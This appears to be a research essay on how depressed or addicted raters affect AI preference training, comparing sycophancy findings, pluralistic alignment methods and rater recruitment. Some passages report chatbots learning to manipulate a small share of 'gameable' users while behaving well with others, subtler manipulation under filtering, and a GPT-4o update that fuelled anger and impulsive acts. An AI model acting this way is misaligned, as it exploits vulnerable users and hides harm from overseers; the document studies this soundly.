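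Both the problem with appreciation and the indifference Elliott describes concern choices about a person's own future. They give a developer some reason to doubt a severely depressed rater's judgment that no advice could help, or that a risk doesn't matter, but almost no reason to doubt her judgment that one explanation is clearer than another.

### When approval misleads in everyone

People who are not depressed also approve of replies that may not serve them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) distinguished three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the user, reframe the situation, or endorse the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed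 therapist.

Two other AI models judged the model's replies to be more soothing in both roles than by default. As a friend, the model endorsed the poster's account more than by default (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed it slightly less (by 0.08). As a therapist, it endorsed the account less (by 0.10) and reframed it more (by 0.22). Chi and colleagues suggest that endorsement can strengthen a distressing interpretation even when the tone is calm. For example, a friend-like reply might agree that a colleague's silence was an insult, while a therapist-like reply might suggest that the colleague was busy.

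They then asked 94 adults in the US to rate some of the replies. These lay raters detected only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. They rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, averaging 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained only on ratings like these would do little to discourage endorsement.

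The 60% figure is imprecise, with an interval from 42% to 75%. The two trained annotators agreed only modestly about endorsement across all the replies they coded (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and endorsement is sometimes right, as when someone has treated the user unfairly. The lay raters judged replies to other people's posts, and nobody measured how the replies affected the people who received them. The study shows that helpfulness ratings can fail to reflect a feature that trained people can see, but not that the feature caused harm.

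Concern about this problem grew as developers began to train models on feedback from ordinary users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with simulated users, repeatedly training a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up and avoid a thumbs-down. In one setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. When every simulated user rewarded support for these temptations, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds, although it was almost entirely harmless at first.

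Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The background for each suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Gameable users can shape a model's behavior even if they are only 2% of users, because users rate their own conversations. If many raters judged the same pair of responses, the other 98% would outvote them. But a model that can tell users apart can give each group the responses that group rewards. Suppose 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others mention that they ask the chatbot about every decision. About 65% of the users who mention this are then gameable, so encouraging all of them earns more approval than giving honest advice.

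Adding safety data to training, or using an AI judge to remove bad conversations, helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulation can't show how often real users reward harmful replies. It also didn't model depression or addiction specifically, since another AI model generated the simulated users' gullibility. One reason Williams and colleagues give for misleading feedback is that people rate a reply before they have seen its longer-term effects, which applies to everybody.

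A few months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check.

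The tests that relied on approval did not catch the problem. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and later said that releasing it had been wrong. It has not said that depressed or addicted users caused the shift. It does say that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which suggests a more general weakness.

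OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Reports of chatbots that agree too readily have continued. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gives ChatGPT users' own accounts of such delusions. The logs came from people with delusions, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among all users. Neither report establishes that training on approval caused the chatbots' behavior.

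### Three ways to respond

A developer who doubts some feedback from depressed or addicted people could give less weight to all of their feedback or to only one kind of judgment, or could ask a better question. Each option needs different evidence.

To justify discounting a rater altogether, the developer would need to show that most of that person's judgments are poor for the purpose at hand. Neither the capacity figures nor the research on choice consistency shows this for people with depression or addiction as a group. It may be true of someone who is intoxicated or in an acute crisis, but those states are temporary, and the developer should first ask whether that person should be rating at all.

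The case is stronger for discounting only the kind of judgment that the condition affects. A man's picks during a craving are a poor guide to how he wants a chatbot to answer him about drink, but the craving is no reason to discount his view of a recipe or a tax explanation. If a severely depressed rater believes that no treatment works, a developer might check that belief against medical evidence while accepting her preferences about tone. In Coyne's terms, her belief is evidence about a fact, while her preferences are evidence about what people want.

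If approval is a poor test of whether a reply wrongly endorses a user's account, it should be discounted for all raters, including those who are well. Discounting only depressed raters' approval would leave most of the problem in place and reduce the influence of people who may know the situation best.

Asking a better question sometimes removes the need to discount a person's feedback. The man who is trying to stop drinking could say, on a calm day, which reply he would want during a craving. His answer would express the second-order preference that his picks don't reveal. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Abraham Rudnick for treatment decisions. Doctors would ask people who have recovered from depression how they want to be treated in a future episode, then compare the answer with what they say when they are ill again. If the two agree, doctors would respect the preference.

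If someone answers differently when depressed than when well, Rudnick would treat the depression first. That makes sense when a patient is refusing treatment that could save their life, but it is less convincing for a chatbot's tone. Someone who is well may have forgotten how exhausting cheerfulness was during depression, so their preference while depressed could better predict how a reply will feel during an episode. People in their first episode also have no earlier answer to consult.

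A more specific question does not always help. When Chi and colleagues gave the lay raters a version of the annotators' checklist, which asked about endorsement directly, the raters still missed 40% of the agreed instances. For some features of a reply, the developer would need trained raters or evidence of what happened to users afterwards.

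## What pluralistic methods do for raters with flat or noisy responses

Better questions and trained raters can improve the feedback a developer gets, but people will still want different replies. Pluralistic alignment methods try to serve these different preferences without averaging them. Researchers have mostly focused on cultural, political and personal differences. Raters with flat or noisy responses pose a further problem, because the choices used to infer their preferences may understate those preferences.

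### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, introduced much of the field's vocabulary. They distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a set of values or a culture.
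- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

If someone writes that nothing has seemed worth doing for weeks, an Overton reply could acknowledge how hard that sounds, suggest seeing a doctor and offer some activities. It would matter little which of these responses had slightly more support among raters, because the reply would include all of them. But an exhausted person may not want to read a long reply that covers everything.

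Steering works well when users say what they want. A user who asks for a plain tone can get one even if her past choices were flat. Steering by group is riskier because, as Sorensen and colleagues warn, broad categories can stereotype people. A setting for "depressed users" could easily do so, since about half of the depressed participants in Arens and Stangier's study chose something other than sad music.

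A distributional model would give each reply as often as raters chose it, so if they chose the upbeat reply 51% of the time, the model would too. A small drop in some raters' consistency would then change the model's behaviour only slightly, but a user who strongly prefers the plain reply would still get the upbeat one about half the time. Sorensen and colleagues add that developers would have to choose which population to match, and that the model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

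Researchers have built systems for all three aims. In Modular Pluralism, a main model works with several models that represent different communities, and another model merges their views into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to produce such an answer directly. For steering, Group Preference Optimization (2023) adapts a model to a group using a few examples of the group's preferences. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), this greatly reduces the cost of maintaining a separate model for each group. For distributional pluralism, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes generating varied perspectives and filtering them to match a population. Developers can test the result against opinion surveys. Lecture slides from Stanford also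 list chatbot preference datasets, such as PRISM, for testing whether a model can adapt to information about a user.

### The 70/30 example under different methods

In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred the upbeat reply by 0.2 and 30% preferred the plain reply by 0.6, so the plain reply was better on average. Suppose the minority's β is 0.5 and the majority's is 1. That is a much larger drop than the research on depression suggests, but it makes the differences between methods easy to see.

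Plain pooling puts the upbeat reply ahead by about 0.05. Reliability weighting, which Liu and colleagues use to learn one reward from raters of differing consistency, widens that lead to about 0.12 because it discounts the minority's picks a second time.

A developer could instead divide each rater's response to this pair by their typical response across many prompts. Suppose the true typical gap is 0.4 in both groups. The minority's low β halves both their response to this pair (from 0.6 to 0.3) and their typical response (from 0.4 to 0.2), so the division cancels β out. The majority's scaled preference is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and the minority's is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The total is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.10, which favours the plain reply.

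The result depends on both groups having the same typical gap. If the minority cared more about replies in general and had a typical gap above about 0.51, scaling would favour the upbeat reply, although the plain one would still have the higher average value. If anhedonia had reduced the minority's typical gap to 0.2, scaling would favour the plain reply by 0.55 and greatly exaggerate its advantage. Scaling treats everyone as having equally strong preferences overall, an ethical choice that raters' picks alone cannot justify.

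Group maximin chooses the reply that minimises the largest loss to any group. Judging by the picks, the minority loses 0.3 with the upbeat reply and the majority loses 0.2 with the plain reply, so the method chooses the plain reply. It would do so even if the minority made up only 1% of raters. But if the minority's β fell below one third, their apparent loss would fall below 0.2 and the method would choose the upbeat reply.

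Four other methods use the same picks. Per-rater shrinkage corrects how each person uses a rating scale but leaves the pooled ranking of replies unchanged. Nash learning looks for a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. Developers can also fit a personal reward model for each rater, then either choose one reply for everyone by counting each model's output as a vote or give each user the reply that their own model scores highest.

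| Method | Result when the minority's β is 0.5 | Reply it favours | Minority β at which it favours the plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | Upbeat ahead by 0.05 | Upbeat | Above 0.79 |
| Reliability weighting | Upbeat ahead by 0.12 | Upbeat | Above 0.89 |
| Per-rater shrinkage | Same order as plain pooling | Upbeat | Above 0.79 |
| Scaling by typical gap | Plain ahead by 0.10 | Plain | Any above 0, if typical gaps are equal |
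| Group maximin | Largest loss is 0.3 with upbeat, 0.2 with plain | Plain | Above 0.33 |
| Nash learning | Upbeat wins 51.3% of comparisons | Upbeat, every time | Above 0.79 |
| Vote among personal models | Upbeat wins by 70 to 30 | Upbeat | None |
| Separate replies | Each group gets its favourite | Both | Any above 0, for the minority's own replies |

The last two rows assume that the developer has enough data to learn which reply each person prefers.

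### Correcting how each rater uses a scale

Some raters use all of a 100-point scale, and others stay near the middle. In *PEBS*, Arnav Raj corrects for this after training a reward model on pooled judgments. For each rater, he fits a straight line that converts the model's scores into that person's ratings. The slope is how many points the rating rises for each unit of score, so it is low for a rater who uses a narrow range. The offset is how high the person rates in general.

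A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls it towards the average rater's line. For the slope, the formula is:

adjusted slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope, where w = T / (T + V)

Here T is the variance of true slopes between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's own slope. Suppose the average slope is 10, a flat rater's is 4 and T is 16. If V is also 16 after six ratings, w is 0.5 and the adjusted slope is 7. After 24 ratings, V falls to 4 and the adjusted slope to 5.2. With little data, the method treats this rater as more responsive than they are. It also uses one estimate of rating noise for everyone, so if an erratic rater and a steady rater have rated equally many similar replies, it pulls both their lines toward the average equally strongly.

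Raj tested the method on PRISM, a collection of feedback from people in 75 countries who talked to 21 different language models. Among 1,394 participants, using one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting a rating. The method reduced this to 23.3 points, or by 8.58%. The reduction was 7.55% when he fitted the lines to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones.

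Most of this gain came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. An offset shifts all of a rater's predicted ratings equally, so it cannot change which reply she is predicted to prefer, and a positive slope cannot reverse the order either. The method therefore predicted people's choices between two replies exactly as well as before, at 68.34%. If the pooled model wrongly predicts that a depressed rater prefers the upbeat reply, adjusting her offset and slope will not correct the mistake.

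Better-calibrated scores can still be useful in training. When Raj trained new models on the comparisons relabeled with these scores, accuracy on choices by people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the adjustment made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and it needed at least five ratings per person to improve on the average line. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual preferences matter. Demographic groups would be a poor substitute for personal data. Of the six traits he examined, only gender was reliably linked to raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

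### A reward model for each person

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, built personal reward models that can disagree about which reply is better. They assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared rewards, which the method learns from everyone's picks:

user's reward = w₁ × first shared reward + w₂ × second shared reward + …

For a new user, the method only has to learn the weights, so a few comparisons can be enough. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Suppose one shared reward scores the upbeat reply 1 point higher than the plain reply, and another scores the plain reply 1 point higher. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 prefers the plain reply by 0.4. If her β is 0.5, her choices suggest a gap of only 0.2, and the fitted weights become 0.4 and 0.6. Her weak response therefore looks like more mixed tastes. If both shared rewards score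 an accurate reply 1 point higher, her personal model does too, whatever her β. The method thus removes some of the effect of low consistency, but only where the shared rewards agree.

In tests, the personal models sometimes predicted choices much better than a pooled model. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training comparisons per person on average. For people whose data was not used to learn the shared rewards, the personal models predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model. Two earlier personalisation methods did worse than pooling on these new users. The advantage was smaller on summaries of Reddit posts judged by 40 paid workers, where the personal models scored 66.7% and the pooled model 64.3% with the larger of two training sets. Bose and colleagues excluded PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and workers with fewer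 than 50 judgments, so the tests provide little evidence about people who find rating tiring and soon stop.

These averages can also hide poor results for noisy raters. Suppose a user prefers one style of reply by a gap of 1, and the developer infers her preference from the majority of her picks. The table gives the chance that most of her picks are for the wrong style.

| Comparisons | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
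|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 32% |
| 11 | 5% | 20% |
| 43 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Low-rank models need fewer comparisons from a noisy user if many people share that user's tastes, because the models also learn from other users' data. But if a preference occurs mainly among flat raters, the data provide only weak evidence of it, and training may never produce a shared reward that represents it. In that case, collecting more comparisons from one user with that preference would not solve the problem.

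Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tried another way to adapt to new people, training a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict a person's next choice from several earlier ones without further training. They prove that a simple one-layer version will make systematic errors for some people if it is given only their choices, even with unlimited examples.

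They call this a fundamental limit of choice data, which is an overstatement. Under their assumptions, an ordinary logistic regression could recover β × gap from unlimited choices. The simple network fails because it applies one fixed linear rule to an average of the choices, and that average grows more slowly as preferences get stronger.

Sun and colleagues solve the problem by adding response times. In their model, a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, which takes longer when the options are close in value. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then

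gap = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

In a test on 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 example choices from people it had not seen in training. With four examples, they raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

Response times could mislead developers about depressed raters. If slower reading doubled a rater's times without changing her preferences, the formula would halve her estimated gap. The formula would make the opposite error for a hasty rater. If his β were 0.5 because he settled for half the usual evidence, it would estimate a true gap of 1 as 2. To avoid both errors, a developer would have to estimate each person's reading speed and threshold. Reading times also depend on the length of the replies, which was not a problem with foods.

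### Worst-off groups, equilibria and votes

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) developed a form of group maximin that needs no group labels. They start with several reward models, assign each person to the one that best predicts their picks, refit each model to its group, and repeat. They then train the language model in small steps, each time raising the reward of the group currently worst off.

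Chakraborty and colleagues found that a single reward can serve a small group badly. When trained on two equally large groups, it predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42.0%. They also had GPT-4 play 60 users from two equally large groups with conflicting preferences, and their method sorted every user into the correct group after four rounds. On one of three datasets, the model trained with their method gave better replies than the original model 60.0% of the time by the second group's standards. Models trained with a single reward did so 52.0% of the time when the groups were equal and 45.1% when the first group was ten times as large. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

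Simulated users who follow written instructions are much easier to sort than real people with depression. Ordinary preference datasets don't label raters as depressed, and clustering groups raters by whatever divides their choices most sharply, which might be a taste for short or long replies, so depressed raters could be spread across every group. Noise makes this worse because having many misassigned people in a group shrinks its apparent gap and makes it less likely to look worst off.

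The maximin rule's result also depends on where each group's rewards are set to zero. In the 70/30 example, giving the upbeat reply 40% of the time equalises the two groups' expected losses at 0.12. But Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' rewards rather than their losses. If each group's less-liked reply has a reward of 0, the rule gives the upbeat reply 60% of the time. A developer cannot learn which zero point is right from raters' picks, because picks reveal only differences between rewards.

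Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this kind of ambiguity, and they recommend the plain average. A defender of maximin could answer that measuring each group's loss from its own favourite reply also removes the ambiguity, but both that loss and the average still shrink as β falls. With the minority's β at 0.5, the average of the two fitted rewards puts the upbeat reply ahead by 0.05, the same margin as pooling.

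Shirali and colleagues also prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous picks, however many there are, but even two picks from the same person help. Suppose a pool of picks splits evenly between two replies. If the raters are indifferent, someone who picks the upbeat reply once will pick it again half the time, whereas if the raters are firmly divided, they will nearly always pick it again. Developers who keep rater identities can tell these cases apart, but a full solution requires separate reward models, which take more compute to train and more space to store. *MPO* (2025) raises a similar objection to maximin and adds that competing objectives make training unstable.

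*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces reward scores with a preference model, which takes two replies and predicts how often a random rater would prefer the first. Developers then look for an equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a game between two policies, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers a newer algorithm for solving it.

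The approach suits the circular preferences that Dong and colleagues describe. In their three-reply example, which no set of scores can fit, giving each reply a third of the time is an equilibrium. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* has a similar example with three kinds of people, where the ideal mix changes only gradually as the share of each kind changes. An equilibrium also wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues derive their worst-case guarantee for Nash learning from this fact.

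Nash learning does not help flat raters when only two replies are available. In the 70/30 example, reducing the minority's β from 1 to 0.5 raises the upbeat reply's win rate from just under half to just over half. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium switches from never giving the upbeat reply to always giving it. Under standard RLHF with the earlier penalty, the probability of giving it rises only from 46% to 56%. Inconsistency has already weakened the flat raters' preference in the picks used to train the preference model, and the equilibrium magnifies that effect.

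Voting can remove the effect of differences in raters' consistency. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines low-rank personal models with a jury. Each juror's model ranks the candidate replies, and a voting rule selects the winner. Freedman points out that doubling or halving all of a juror's weights leaves the ranking unchanged. A rater who responds half as strongly to everything therefore casts the same ballot as a more responsive rater with the same tastes, provided the developer has estimated those tastes correctly.

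The vote also doesn't measure how much people care, so the upbeat reply wins 70 to 30. Freedman's test used simulated jurors with values meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. With 20 comparisons from each juror, the fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of pairs correctly. When a jury mixed all three centuries, the voting rules often chose different winners, so the choice of rule matters most for juries with the greatest disagreement.

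### When a personal model outlasts the mood

A model that learns a user's preferences while she is depressed may keep acting on them after she recovers. Suppose she chooses between a plain reply and an upbeat one each week, and picks the plain one throughout a 20-week episode. After recovering, she always picks the upbeat one. A model that counts all her picks equally needs another 20 weeks just to become neutral. If the chatbot has stopped producing upbeat replies in the meantime, she may never get to show that her preference has changed.

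Personalisation also removes the protection that other raters provide. The man who is trying to stop drinking prefers the permissive reply during cravings. People who are not craving a drink can outvote him when ratings are pooled, but the choices he makes during cravings may be most of the evidence a personal model has about what he wants. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on feedback from simulated users had already learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who rewarded it, and a separate reward for each user would make this easier.

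Defenders can answer that developers should update personal models instead of giving them up. Freedman proposes a sliding window that drops jurors recruited more than a set number of rounds ago. If values change by at most d per round and the window covers k rounds, old data adds an error of at most d × (k − 1) / 2. A window could also work for one person. If the model used only the recovered user's last ten picks, it would become neutral after five weeks instead of 20. But ten picks reveal little about a noisy rater, so a window short enough to track her mood may be too short to show her tastes.

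A pooled model also has a drawback, because it gives her the same compromise whether she is ill or well. For tone, an outdated personal model may be better, since the harm is usually small and she can ask for something different. An outdated model is much harder to defend for advice about drinking or self-harm. Developers could let personal rewards affect the tone and length of replies but not whether the chatbot encourages something dangerous. This would fit with Sorensen and colleagues, who favour steering only within an acceptable range.

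Users could also set their preferences directly. The depressed user could ask for a plain tone without first showing that she prefers it through dozens of picks. Someone with little energy may never open a settings page, so the chatbot might have to offer the choice during a conversation. If the setting expired after a few weeks and the chatbot asked again, she could change it if she felt better.

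## Choosing the raters

What a developer learns from raters' judgments depends on whom it recruits, though a user can ask for a plain tone regardless of who the raters were. A group may have little influence because few of its members are raters, or because pooling the ratings reduces the influence of those who are. Better pooling can help with the second problem, but it can't supply judgments from people who never rated a reply.

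Researchers sometimes exclude people on purpose. *DEPAC* (2023), a collection of speech recordings for detecting depression and anxiety, excluded anyone with chronic alcohol or drug dependency in the past five years. A preference dataset with the same rule would contain no ratings from these people, and reweighting the other ratings could not replace them. Other people are left out unintentionally. For example, someone in hospital with severe depression is unlikely to be doing paid rating work.

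### Depression among paid online workers

People with milder depression may be more common among paid raters than in the general population. In *The Turker Blues*, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues (2019) surveyed two large samples of US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about the nine diagnostic symptoms of depression, and applied the usual five-symptom rule for major depression, counting only symptoms present on more than half the days.

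Careless answers made a large difference, as the table shows. A suspicious address is an internet address that suggested a fake account or a worker outside the US.

| Workers | Major depression, first sample (2,692 people) | Second sample (2,354 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every attention check | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| Failed one check | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| Failed two or more | 31.5% | 55.1% |
| Suspicious address | 38.6% | 61.9% |

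Without any data cleaning, the rates would have been 18.5% and 27.5%. Ophir and colleagues conclude that depression is still 1.6 to 3.6 times as common among attentive workers as in the general population. The lower ratio compares 11.0% with the 7% of Americans found in clinical interviews to have major depression in a given year. The higher ratio compares 12.9% with the 3.6% found in a national survey that used the same questionnaire.

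The fairest comparison is between the second sample and the national survey, which gives a ratio of about three. Even that may be too high, because the national survey's interviewers asked their questions face to face and, as the Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed* points out, people may be franker online. But 15.5% of the attentive workers said they took antidepressants or mood stabilisers, compared with 7.1% in the national survey, which suggests that much of the gap is real. Differences in age, income, health, exercise and similar factors explained 43% of the gap. Some of the rest may come from depressed people choosing work they can do at home, or from the isolation of the work.

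These workers did many kinds of online tasks in 2018, and there is much less evidence about people who rate AI replies today. The nearest recent figures come from *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which studied content moderators and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers around Seattle. In the comparison group, 30.8% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a common cut-off for probable depression. Trained interviewers found no current mood disorders in the same 26 people, although 15.4% had a current alcohol use disorder. With so few people, the true rate of mood disorders could still be around 11%, and the rate of alcohol use disorder could be anywhere from about 4% to 35%.

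The choice of cut-off affects the measured rate of depression as much as the choice of workers does. In *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of 411 Mechanical Turk workers scored 10 or more, even after the researchers removed people who failed control questions. That is more than three times the rate Ophir and colleagues found with their stricter rule. A developer who compared the 37% with a national figure based on clinical interviews would greatly overestimate how many of its raters were depressed.

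### Can more raters make up for less influence?

Suppose pooling gives each depressed rater half as much influence as any other rater. The group's total influence is then about 0.8 times its population share if depression is 1.6 times as common among raters as in the population, and about 1.8 times if it is 3.6 times as common. The share formula used earlier gives slightly higher figures, 0.83 and 1.9, because halving one group's influence also reduces the total.

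A loss of half is much larger than the research on depression suggests. With β = 0.89, a rough conversion of Pike and Robinson's conventional estimate, depressed people's total influence would be 1.4 to 3.2 times their population share. Their influence would fall below their population share only if β were below about 0.61 at the low end of Ophir and colleagues' range, or below about 0.25 at the high end.

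Developers therefore cannot assume that depressed people as a group are underweighted. When feedback is pooled, an individual depressed rater might still have less than an equal share of the influence. Including extra depressed raters also does not represent everyone with depression, because people who are too ill to work are still missing.

Reweighting raters to match the population could make things worse by giving depressed raters too little influence. Suppose 11.0% of a developer's raters are depressed, and it reweights them to match the 3.6% in the national survey. If β is 0.5 for these raters and 1 for the others, their influence falls from 5.8% of the total to 1.8%, half their population share. Reweighting corrects for the surplus of depressed raters but not for the influence they lose because their ratings are less consistent.

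### Who supplies feedback now

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers usually hire them through specialised vendors, and a typical contract delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. An episode of depression can easily last that long, so a rater may produce all their data during a single episode.

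Ordinary users also give feedback, by choosing between two replies in an app or pressing a thumbs-up button. Many of them probably have some symptoms of anxiety, stress or depression. Euronews (2026) describes a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos, in which 68% were potentially affected, at least mildly, under a very broad definition. More than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI. The figures don't show who gives feedback, though, and people with little energy might rarely do so.

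Some projects recruit members of the public to include a wider range of views. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked their 1,500 participants about age, gender, work, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, language and country. Participants also described their values in their own words. None of the background questions they list concerns mental health, so a researcher can't use those questions to compare depressed participants with others.

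Meta's larger Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to estimate how consistent each person is. The dataset also includes subsets for each country balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by health. OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than a thousand people worldwide to judge replies and compared their views with the company's written rules for its models.

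Researchers who publish human judgments often say little about who made them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from language technology papers. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of the tasks, but reported whether there was any training for only 19%. For subjective tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting characteristics such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. Their examples do not include health, and they warn against collecting sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

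The choice of raters can matter even when the average result looks good. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly let a small group of PRISM participants pick their favourite model, then checked how well that model suited other people. In the US sample, 100 white participants picked models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by 100 representative participants, but people who were not white were worse off. Something similar could happen to depressed users if their preferences differ from other people's, but nobody can test this the same way without a measure of depression.

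### Psychiatrists as stand-ins

A developer might avoid asking about raters' health by having clinicians judge replies on depressed users' behalf. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well clinicians agree. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales covering qualities such as empathy and potential harm.

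The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every scale. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies to messages about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The psychiatrists' ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points for suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations caused as much disagreement as those about suicide.

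On a second measure, agreement on how clearly a reply set out the limits of AI was negative (−0.203), meaning the ratings were further apart than chance would produce. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this scale and wanted an explicit reminder that the writer was an AI. The most lenient thought it enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a developer who collects comparisons. Both measures count a difference in strictness as disagreement, even if all three psychiatrists would rank the replies in the same order. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 for limits to 96% of the replies that the most lenient gave a 4, but the strictest gave nearly every reply a 2, which looks more like a different standard than an opposite ranking. The three might agree more often about which of two replies is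 better, but Jafari and colleagues did not ask them to choose.

Some disagreements would still appear in comparisons, though. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third looked for cultural sensitivity. The first might prefer a cautious but cold reply that the second would reject.

Adding psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average of nine psychiatrists would have a reliability of about 0.77, which researchers usually call excellent. That average would be useful evidence about whether a reply is dangerous. But even a perfectly reliable average would measure only what psychiatrists think, and Jafari and colleagues did not compare it with what patients want.

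### Ways to recruit and measure depressed raters

A developer who wants depressed people's own judgments could oversample them. Suppose 7% of the population is depressed, and the developer recruits 300 depressed raters in a panel of 1,000 instead of the expected 70. It can then weight each depressed rater by 0.23 and everyone else by 1.33, so that the two groups still count for 7% and 93% of the total. The extra raters let the developer estimate what depressed people want much more precisely.

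Reweighting makes the pooled result less precise. The number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is about 800 here. It also restores only the group's headcount share, so any loss of influence from a low β remains. The developer could double the weight of raters with β = 0.5 to offset that loss, but then it would be assuming that their weak response does not reflect a smaller stake.

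Another option is to recruit a separate panel of people with depression or addiction. The online research company Prolific already lets researchers select people by mental health condition, and *A Conditional Companion* (2026) used a second survey to ask participants which conditions medical professionals had diagnosed. A panel can answer questions that ordinary comparisons leave out, such as whether both replies would be unhelpful. It could also include people who have recovered and remember what they wanted during an episode.

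However, volunteers for a mental health panel may not be typical. In *The Relationship Between Smartphone-Recorded Environmental Audio and Symptomatology of Anxiety and Depression*, 37% of a sample recruited through Prolific screened positive for depression, and the researchers suggest that people who struggle with their mental health may have been more likely to join. Recruiting a whole panel through one vendor adds another problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who share working conditions may make similar judgments, which reduces how much each one adds. The number of raters has to be divided by

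1 + (raters in the group − 1) × correlation between them

If the ratings from 200 raters at one vendor had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they would provide about as much information as ratings from ten independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among AI raters, but the possibility is a good reason to recruit from several places.

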